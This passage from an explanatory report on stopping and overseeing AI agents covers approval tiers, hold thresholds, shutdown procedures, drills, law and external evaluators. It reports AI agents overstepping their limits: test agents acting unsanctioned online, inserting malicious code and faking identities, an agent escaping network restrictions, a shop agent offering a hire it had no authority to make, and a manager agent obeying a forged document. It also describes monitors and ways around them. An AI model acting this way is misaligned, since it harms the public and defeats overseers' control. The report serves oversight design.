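The first four leave something running. A paused agent's credentials still work, so anyone who has copied them can use them. An agent without credentials can still send messages to other agents, and isolating its machine does not recall an order the supplier has already received. In the password case, the firm should change the password first, because that also makes any copies useless.

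The best kind of stop may depend on whether anyone is there to respond. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions when customers use the model. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. If another company's software uses Astra through the API, the task stops, presumably because there may be no user to ask.

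### Decisions taken in advance

An automatic stop, like the £10,000 limit, carries out a decision that people made when they set its trigger, even if the stop happens months later and at night. The firm should therefore record who set each trigger, why, and when someone will review it. Otherwise an engineer who adjusts a threshold to reduce false alarms may unknowingly decide whether a warehouse gets its boxes.

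People can't foresee every case, so some stops need approval when they arise. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers of approval for AI agents that work with security teams in finance.

| Tier | Actions | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible work such as looking up a threat, sorting alerts and writing summaries | None; the agent acts alone |
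| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible containment and draft notices to regulators | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Severe, hard-to-reverse or legally binding actions, those that affect customers, and containment with side effects | Explicit approval by a named person, with a recorded reason |

For the packaging firm, pausing the agent would normally belong in Tier 2. A full shutdown would belong in Tier 3, since it could leave orders half placed. Isolating a machine could belong in either tier, depending on what else runs on it.

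The scheme is less convincing for urgent holds. In the paper's worked example, an email appears to impersonate a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, and it recommends holding the payment. That puts the case in Tier 2, so the workflow halts until an analyst countersigns. But the payment hold also waits for that signature, so the money could leave in the meantime. A bank could avoid this by allowing an automatic one-hour hold and requiring a countersignature to extend it.

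Another difficulty is that an AI agent chooses the tier, based on the type of action, the severity, the agent's confidence and whether the action can be undone. An agent that mistook a harmful shutdown for a reversible one could bypass the named approver. Fatouros and colleagues set a target of at least 0.9 out of 1 for correct routing, averaged across the tiers, but have not yet run the test. An average could also hide a few serious cases sent to Tier 1. It would be safer to fix the tier for each kind of stop beforehand, and let the agent move a case up but not down.

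### When a hold is worth its cost

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to pay a £200,000 invoice into a supplier's new bank account, and the monitor suspects that a fraudster has changed the account details. The rule used earlier for the £5,900 order comes from comparing two expected costs. Here *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* is £200,000 and *C* is the cost of a needless hold. If a hold prevents the whole loss, then:

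- letting the payment through costs *pL* on average;
- holding it costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, because the firm pays *C* only if the payment was honest.

Holding is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*L* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

If a late payment would cost £2,000 in fees, the threshold is 2,000 / 202,000, or about 1%. But if the payment secures the firm's Christmas stock and missing the deadline would cost £500,000 in lost sales, the threshold is 500,000 / 700,000, or about 71%.

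Among payments right at the 1% threshold, the firm would hold about 100 honest ones for each fraudulent one. Those 100 needless holds would cost £200,000, exactly what the firm saves by catching the fraud. In the example of the €184,000 transfer, a hold would be worthwhile unless a needless one cost more than about €450,000, if 0.71 were a reliable probability and the bank stood to lose the whole sum.

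A stop that comes too late to prevent the whole loss needs stronger evidence than an early one. If it saves only a fraction *s* of the loss, *sL* replaces *L* in the formula. For example, if the fraudster has already moved 90% of the £200,000, a hold that costs £2,000 can save only £20,000, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%.

A monitor can estimate *p*, but *L* and *C* depend on what the firm values, so the accountable owner should choose them, with the finance director's agreement for sums this large. The purchasing department has a reason to overstate *C* because it bears most of the cost of late orders, while a security team has a reason to understate it if it is responsible for fraud but not for empty warehouses. The monitor's vendor should not choose these values through default settings, since it bears neither cost.

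Owners should also count losses that fall on other people. If an agent might expose patients' records, the hospital's own accounts would show only a small part of *L*. Some harms do not belong in the calculation. A hospital could reasonably forbid an agent to change a drug dose without a doctor's approval, however large the losses from delay.

OpenAI accepts that it or its customers will sometimes incur *C*. It warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work by mistake, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but doesn't estimate how often this will happen.

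### The case for automatic stops from trading

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, staff had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market because it did not register that customers' orders had already been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders and traded more than 397 million shares.

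The average loss was about $10 million a minute, so five minutes spent finding someone to authorise a stop would have cost around $50 million. Staff also made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old code too. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. An automatic stop at even ten times that limit would probably have prevented most of the loss, without anyone needing to understand the fault first.

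Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one algorithm without stopping the rest. Article 2 requires the firm's compliance staff to have either direct access to the kill functionality or contact at all times with the people who have that access.

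Article 12 requires firms to have a kill function but does not require it to trigger automatically, so a person can decide when to use it. Other rules require automatic limits on orders. A kill function cancels unexecuted orders but does not reverse completed trades. It could have limited Knight's losses, but the firm would still have had to sell the shares it had bought by mistake.

Automatic stops suit trading because losses grow fast and a firm that stops usually gives up only some profit. They suit a purchasing agent that suddenly places 500 orders in a minute for similar reasons. They don't suit an agent that runs a factory's cooling system, because the equipment keeps producing heat after the agent stops.

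### When stopping is dangerous

In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had failed to recognise that she was under the car. Pulling over is normally a sensible way for a faulty car to end a trip, but it was the wrong response with a person underneath.

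A firm therefore has to work out what a safe state is before it gives a monitor a stop button. If an agent is moving patient records between two databases, stopping it immediately could leave a record in neither. It would be safer to let the agent finish the current record, check it and then stop. If an agent controls cooling, a simpler controller or a person must take over before the agent stops. In the formula, *C* has to include any damage the stop causes, which can raise the threshold well above 50%.

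An attacker who cannot crash the monitor may still be able to trigger a false stop. Some websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker can lock out the owner by entering wrong passwords. Similarly, if the packaging firm freezes all payments whenever an invoice contains text that looks like an instruction to an AI agent, a competitor could stop the firm's purchasing by sending it such an invoice.

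An attacker can also weaken the defence by setting off false triggers. Suppose a trigger fires 100 times a year, 5 of those cases are real fraud, and the threshold for a hold is 1%. At 5%, every case justifies a hold. If an attacker adds 900 false triggers, the share of real cases falls to 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Under the formula, the firm should then stop holding these payments, and the next fraudulent one would go through. The firm would do better to add a second check that separates real cases from fake ones, such as calling the supplier on its old number. It can also limit automatic stops to one supplier or one payment, and require a person's approval to freeze the whole system.

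### What a complete shutdown includes

Suppose the purchasing agent starts three helper agents, one for each supplier, and each helper starts two more to compare prices. Stopping the first agent leaves nine others running. A recursive shutdown stops an agent, the agents it started, the agents those started, and so on. The firm could carry it out in this order:

1. **Block new agents and new jobs.** Otherwise a helper could start another agent during the shutdown.
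2. **Revoke every agent's credentials,** including temporary ones that helpers obtained for themselves.
3. **Cancel queued actions,** such as scheduled payments and failed orders that software will try again.
4. **Stop all the agents,** letting each reach a safe state first where that matters.
5. **Check that activity has ended,** using records that the agents cannot change.

The firm can follow this procedure only if it knows which agents exist. It also needs to know what else depends on a helper before stopping it, because a helper that serves two agents should not stop just because one of them does. Credentials that expire every ten minutes are a useful backstop, because an agent missing from the firm's list would lose access within ten minutes unless it could renew them.

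Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military case in which a stop order only partly works. An operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main interface confirms the order, but a helper agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service. The confirmation shows only that one part of the system received the order. The article recommends checking records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and log their effects.

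Confirming that activity has ended also takes time. If a failed order can be retried after 24 hours, an hour without orders is little evidence that activity has stopped. The firm should keep watching for longer than the longest delay in any of its queues.

The Australian Government's *Decommission* guidance requires the government's agencies, when they retire an AI system, to shut down individual agents securely and to decommission or repurpose the computing resources dedicated to the system, including shared components.

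A firm may not be able to shut down every agent involved in a task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that an organisation can intervene unilaterally across a group of agents only if it governs all of them. If the packaging firm's agent has passed a job to a supplier's agent, the firm can revoke access to its own systems and ask the supplier to stop, but it cannot shut down the supplier's agent. The two firms would need to agree in a contract who must answer such a request, and how quickly.

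### How the UK AI Security Institute stopped its agents

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing models' hacking skills. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

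On the morning of 28 July, security software flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. The account attributes these decisions to the institute without naming any official who made them.

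One hour is a good response time, but the agents' misconduct had begun on 25 July. AISI detected the traffic afterwards through its general security monitoring, and had no monitor built to watch the test live. It has since said it will introduce one that can block actions as they happen.

Ending the runs also did not remove what the agents had left online. One agent had posted public instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these instructions. If AISI had stopped only the first agent, others could have continued its work. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the remaining material and notify the users involved. It found no evidence that real-world harm resulted.

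### Stand-down drills

Organisations need to rehearse shutting down their agents, because a procedure that looks complete may still miss one. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. The article argues that organisations should drill agents working as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what they do together. It also argues that no agent should get system access until it has passed.

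Checking the agent's access matters more than whether it agrees to stop, because it could acknowledge the order and carry on, or stop in a drill but not in a real emergency. Revoking its credentials should work in either case, provided it has no others.

The packaging firm could run a drill with test accounts and an imaginary supplier. It would start all ten agents, schedule a payment for the next morning, and order a shutdown in the middle of the task. It would then measure the time until the last tool call and check whether the payment went out. The Eurasia Review article warns against reporting only the average time. If nine drills take one minute each and the tenth takes 31, the average is four minutes, but an agent might keep ordering for 31 minutes.

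The article also advises organisations to practise essential work without the AI, and to test again after they change the model, its tools or its permissions. If nobody at the packaging firm can still order boxes by hand, the director will hesitate to shut the agent down. Both articles argue for drills but report no results from any, so it is still not known how often agents or procedures would fail them.

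### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The article does not specify when they must stop the system.

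Article 26(5) does so for deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use. A company that found its recruitment agent rejecting older applicants because of their age would have to suspend it, even in the middle of a hiring season. Deployers must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority of the risk without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

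Somebody still has to judge whether there is enough reason to suspend the agent. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but each organisation chooses those people. If the recruitment firm's overseer has to ask a sales director for permission to suspend the agent, the overseer arguably lacks the authority the Act requires.

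Many agents fall outside these rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to agents built to work largely without people. The packaging firm could adopt the same rules voluntarily, but the Act would probably not require it to suspend its agent.

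The United States is considering a "kill switch" law that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down high-risk AI systems. Daniel Popovski, an adviser at the Governance Institute of Australia, objects that a "big red button" mentality undermines accountability and that preventing agents from going wrong matters more. Prevention is better when it works, but preventive limits sometimes fail, so the importance of prevention is a poor reason to do without a stop button.

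### When nobody answers

If an agent starts sending out customer records while the purchasing director is on a plane, the alert can go to the director's deputies. The firm also has to decide what happens if they do not answer or cannot agree. In most cases the agent should stay paused, because letting it continue could do more harm than a needless pause. If stopping is more dangerous, the default should be to hand the work to a person or a simpler system.

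The packaging firm can also allow more people to stop an agent than to restart it. Any engineer on call could pause the agent, but only the director could let it continue, after looking at the evidence. Similarly, under the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, releasing a machine's emergency stop must not restart the machine, but only make it possible to restart it.

OpenAI adopted a default of this kind in August 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring sends the most urgent alerts to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The teams therefore need to be nearly certain before they let the activity continue. Requiring 99% certainty, for example, would make sense if wrongly letting it continue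 did about 100 times as much harm as pausing it needlessly.

On 20 September, an automatic shutdown failed during one of OpenAI's training runs. An agent that was supposed to have no live internet access had found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* adds that the subsequent shutdown failure led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert was acknowledged.

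The alert worked, and somebody responded quickly. But staff who expect software to stop dangerous runs may assume that a run that continues is not dangerous. Each alert could prevent this mistake by showing whether an automatic stop was due and whether it worked. If a stop was due but failed, the person on call should stop the run before looking for the reason.

### Who decided OpenAI's training pauses?

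OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in 2026, and the pauses differed in scope.

| Pause | What stopped | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Gradually, after a check of each workload |
| Two-week pause, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
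| Largest planned training run | The run itself, while smaller training and tests continued | 28 August |
| After the 20 September incident | All other training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |

OpenAI announced each decision itself. Its August post uses "we" throughout and names no person or committee. In the September report, quoted by Business Standard, the company says it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" on the wider pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which suggests the government had not ordered the delay.

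Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, the chief executive or a person they designate makes final decisions, and the board can reverse them. Neither the August post nor the quoted passages of the September report connect the pauses to that procedure, so an outsider cannot tell whether the board took part or whether anyone objected.

The monitors seem to have played little part in the wider pauses. An alert on 20 September concerned one training run, and the rule OpenAI had announced in August would have paused that activity. To stop all comparable work, someone had to judge that other runs might have the same weakness and that stopping them was worth the delay. OpenAI says its new security standards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

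The company also decided when to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The stress test by METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

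A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models that became too powerful for it to control, but Axios reports that the company rolled back the commitment in February 2026.

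## Can an observer overrule a commercial decision?

Most of a company's decisions are commercial, such as what to buy, what price to accept and when to release a product. An observer may disagree with any of them, but whether it may stop one depends on what is wrong with the decision. Suppose the purchasing agent prepares these orders, each on a different day.

| Order | What is wrong | What the monitor may do | Who settles it |
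|---|---|---|---|
| £5,900 with a supplier that already has £6,200 of orders that day | Unauthorised: it breaks the £10,000 limit | Block it under the limit | The purchasing director, who can grant an exception |
| £4,000 with a supplier whose name resembles one on a sanctions list | Possibly unlawful | Hold it and escalate it | The firm's lawyer |
| £5,900 for boxes that another supplier sells for £5,300 | A poor bargain, but within the agent's authority | Report the difference | The purchasing director |

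The monitor can block the unauthorised packaging order without judging whether it is a good idea, because the firm never gave the agent the power to place it, even at half price.

The sanctions case is harder. If the supplier's name and registration number both match an entry on the sanctions list, the firm can have the monitor refuse the order automatically. If only the name is similar, the supplier may be a different company, so somebody has to check its owners and address. This should be the firm's lawyer rather than the director, who can waive the firm's own limit but not the law. If the monitor decided these cases, the firm would have to defend in court a legal judgement that nobody there had made.

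The £5,900 order may be the better choice. Suppose the cheaper supplier, which charges £5,300, misses one delivery in ten, and each missed delivery costs the firm £8,000. Missed deliveries then add an average of £800 to each order, bringing its cost to £6,100. The purchasing director may know from experience that the supplier is unreliable, but this probably doesn't appear in the agent's trajectory. A monitor that cancelled orders because of their price would in effect be making the director's decisions without having the director's information or being responsible for the result.

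If a rule set a maximum price, such as £1.10 a box, the monitor could block some poor bargains as unauthorised orders. A very bad bargain can also be a sign of wrongdoing, such as fraud. If the agent pays three times the market price to a company that the director's brother owns, the monitor should escalate the order to someone other than the director.

### The shop with an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested giving one AI agent authority over another's commercial decisions. Claudius, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added another agent, named Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager. Seymour Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that every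 financial decision needed the manager's approval.

| Measure | After the manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests to treat customers leniently | More than 100 refused, and about eight times as many approved |

The manager therefore approved roughly 89% of the requests. It also replaced discounts with refunds, which cost the shop more because a full refund returns the whole price, while a customer with a 20% discount still pays 80% of it. The number of discounts alone would have made the manager look strict.

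The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects that this happened in spite of the manager. Anthropic had also moved Claudius to newer models, improved its web search and shown it what each item had cost, and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. Because Anthropic kept changing the set-up, the figures don't show how much each factor contributed. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The manager had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, which Anthropic attributes to both agents running on the same underlying model.

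The manager did not catch an unlawful deal. An employee asked Claudius to fix a price for onions to be bought in January. Claudius and the manager were both ready to agree to a contract for 400 pounds of onions, under which one party would pay the other the difference if the market price moved. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan. The contract was worth only $260, so it would have passed almost any spending limit.

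Claudius also went beyond its authority. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour. Someone pointed out that Claudius had no power to employ people and that the offer was below California's minimum wage. Claudius answered that the manager would have had to approve the hire anyway, but the manager said yes so often that this was a weak check. Anthropic had kept one stronger check by giving Claudius no access to a payment system, so it had to go through a person before buying anything.

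The Wall Street Journal's newsroom later tested the same two agents. According to To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5. The journalists also staged a "boardroom coup" against the manager, using a fabricated document in which the board appeared to suspend the manager's power to approve decisions, and the manager accepted it. An overseer's authority should therefore depend on permissions that only certain people can change, not on messages that anyone can send it.

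Andon Labs has since given agents more commercial freedom, but it remains accountable for what they do. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for the company's San Francisco store. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so a worker with a grievance can complain to the company or sue it.

### Why auditors do not run what they audit

Companies had to separate checking from managing long before they used AI. Internal auditors examine whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers under review. They do not run the departments they audit, because then they would be judging their own decisions. If the packaging firm's auditor approved exceptions to the spending limit all year, the auditor would have a reason to conclude in December that the firm had handled those exceptions well.

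Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* how developers of the most capable models could adopt this arrangement. They argue that outside assessments focus on particular capabilities and safeguards, and that there is little evidence of anyone checking whether the company as a whole follows its own safety framework. Internal auditors could work at three levels.

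| Level | What auditors would examine | How fast findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether filters reliably block harmful output | Fast | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, escalation, and the conditions a model must meet before release | Slowly | Low |

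Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, and their results soon become obsolete as people find new ways around the model's safeguards. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay useful for longer, but a company with an excellent committee can still have a dangerous model. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining audits at different levels.

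They also favour mixed staffing, with a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The executive proposes an audit plan, and the board approves it. The company can share sensitive material with only a few auditors, or let them read it in a secure room. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would usually find three new ones. Some controls therefore need more frequent or even continuous checks.

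The proposal fits a commitment many developers have already made. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose who does the work. The paper proposes a design and does not test whether internal audit would make a frontier company safer. It also cites a concern that real independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders, and a direct line to the board helps less if the founder dominates the board.

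### Should an auditor have a veto?

Managers can ignore an auditor who has no veto. Suppose an auditor finds that a company has not finished a required safety test, and the chief executive releases the model anyway. The finding may then serve mainly as evidence, after an accident, that someone knew the test was unfinished.

A veto would prevent this, but it would also make the auditor partly responsible for the business. Every release would have the auditor's approval, which managers could cite when something went wrong. The auditor would also have a reason to be too cautious, since people would blame it for a harmful release but seldom for blocking a useful one. If the board later asked the auditor whether the company's release decisions had been sound, the auditor would be assessing decisions it had helped make.

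This reasoning does not count against every veto. In many countries, a company cannot sell a new medicine without a regulator's permission. The regulator takes responsibility for that decision as a public body, and courts can review it. The case against a general veto is strongest when the veto would belong to an auditor who also has to judge how well the company makes commercial decisions.

The board could avoid most of the difficulty by giving the auditor a narrower power. It could decide in advance that no model may be released until certain tests are complete, and let the auditor certify whether they are. The auditor would be applying the board's rule, much as the monitor applies the £10,000 limit. For other findings, the board could require managers to answer in writing by a set date, and the auditor could bring a poor answer to the board. The board could still release the model, but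 it could not later claim that it hadn't been warned.

Auditors may also delay a release without a formal veto. Gomez and colleagues note that audits of a model can do this directly, because the company may have to repeat tests. Whether this happens depends on when the auditors start.

### METR's reviews in 2026

After Claude Opus 4.6 was released, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe enabled by the model's misconduct was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting arguments weak. It thought Anthropic's tests might have missed misconduct because the model could recognise when it was being tested.

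METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its confidence in the release's safety therefore rested partly on evidence gathered after the release. By then, even a veto would have done little except let METR demand that Anthropic withdraw the model.

The review also covered what Anthropic kept from the public. In the full document, METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. To review another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, METR (2026) used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers therefore had the opinion of a reviewer who had seen the missing evidence, though they could not check it themselves.

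METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further by examining companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The process had four steps:

1. **Access.** Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and supplied private information about how it used and monitored AI.
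2. **Private report.** METR wrote a separate report for each company.
3. **Clearance.** Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
4. **Publication.** METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week beforehand. It made small edits after their comments, but did not need their approval.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very hard to stop. METR did not need the companies' approval for this conclusion, although some earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

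The companies still had considerable influence. Before approving the use of its private information, a company could leave without METR telling anyone, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

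Evaluators' dependence on companies for access to models is a bigger problem than payment. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluation work, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator that accepts no fee can still become unable to do the work if a company stops cooperating.

The stress test of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August gave evaluators deeper access but less freedom to publish. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that METR and Redwood Research could examine internal code and talk to some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers of the summary therefore could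 not tell whether the full report was more critical.

### What the companies promised and what they agreed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, pledged the same and promised outsiders "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published the principles it wanted such evaluators to follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. Allowing that time is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but the need for fixes is a weak reason to delay a finding that a company has broken its own rules.

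The agreements that followed differed considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
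| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | Two reports; redactions only for confidentiality | Editorial control, but redactions and no results on internal-only models |

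None of the reported terms includes a power to block a release. The evaluators can investigate, criticise and, within limits, publish.

Anthropic's terms are more generous. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. METR has to keep the team's work separate even from its own researchers on other Anthropic projects. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish before the announcement, but that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

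The right to publish can matter even when the disagreement is small. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but only readers of both versions could see how close that estimate was to two.

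METR's terms do not apply to Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has narrower access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with. That rule is sound because Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation fee by upsetting Anthropic.

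Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they work for an authority that can give the bank orders. Anthropic chose METR, and METR doesn't work for such an authority.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four evaluators. Apollo Research would look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control. METR would study misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would check the quality of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, would help monitor and debug training.

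Many AI safety researchers said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could reveal concerns that never reach a formal document. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee the company has not pre-approved.

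OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Evaluators can also ask to speak to other employees. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, one of the evaluators, acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's and promises to publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

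Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This guards against rumours and honest mistakes. But interviews are most valuable for facts that appear in no record, such as a manager's spoken instruction to skip a test, and Apollo could not publish such facts without OpenAI's help. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its limits an essential part of the pilot.

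Employees may have become more reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one described former colleagues as afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence behind the dismissals, but employees who are unsure may decide it is safer not to talk.

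Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say on much of its subject. This is fair criticism of the word "independent", but an evaluator can still find serious faults within a narrow scope, as METR and Redwood Research did in the summer. The larger gap is that, as thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, one of the first things an internal auditor would check. thezvi also compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

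### Who can block a release?

Four groups could in principle stop a company from releasing a model.

| Who | Power over a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Can delay or cancel it at any time | Gains from going ahead |
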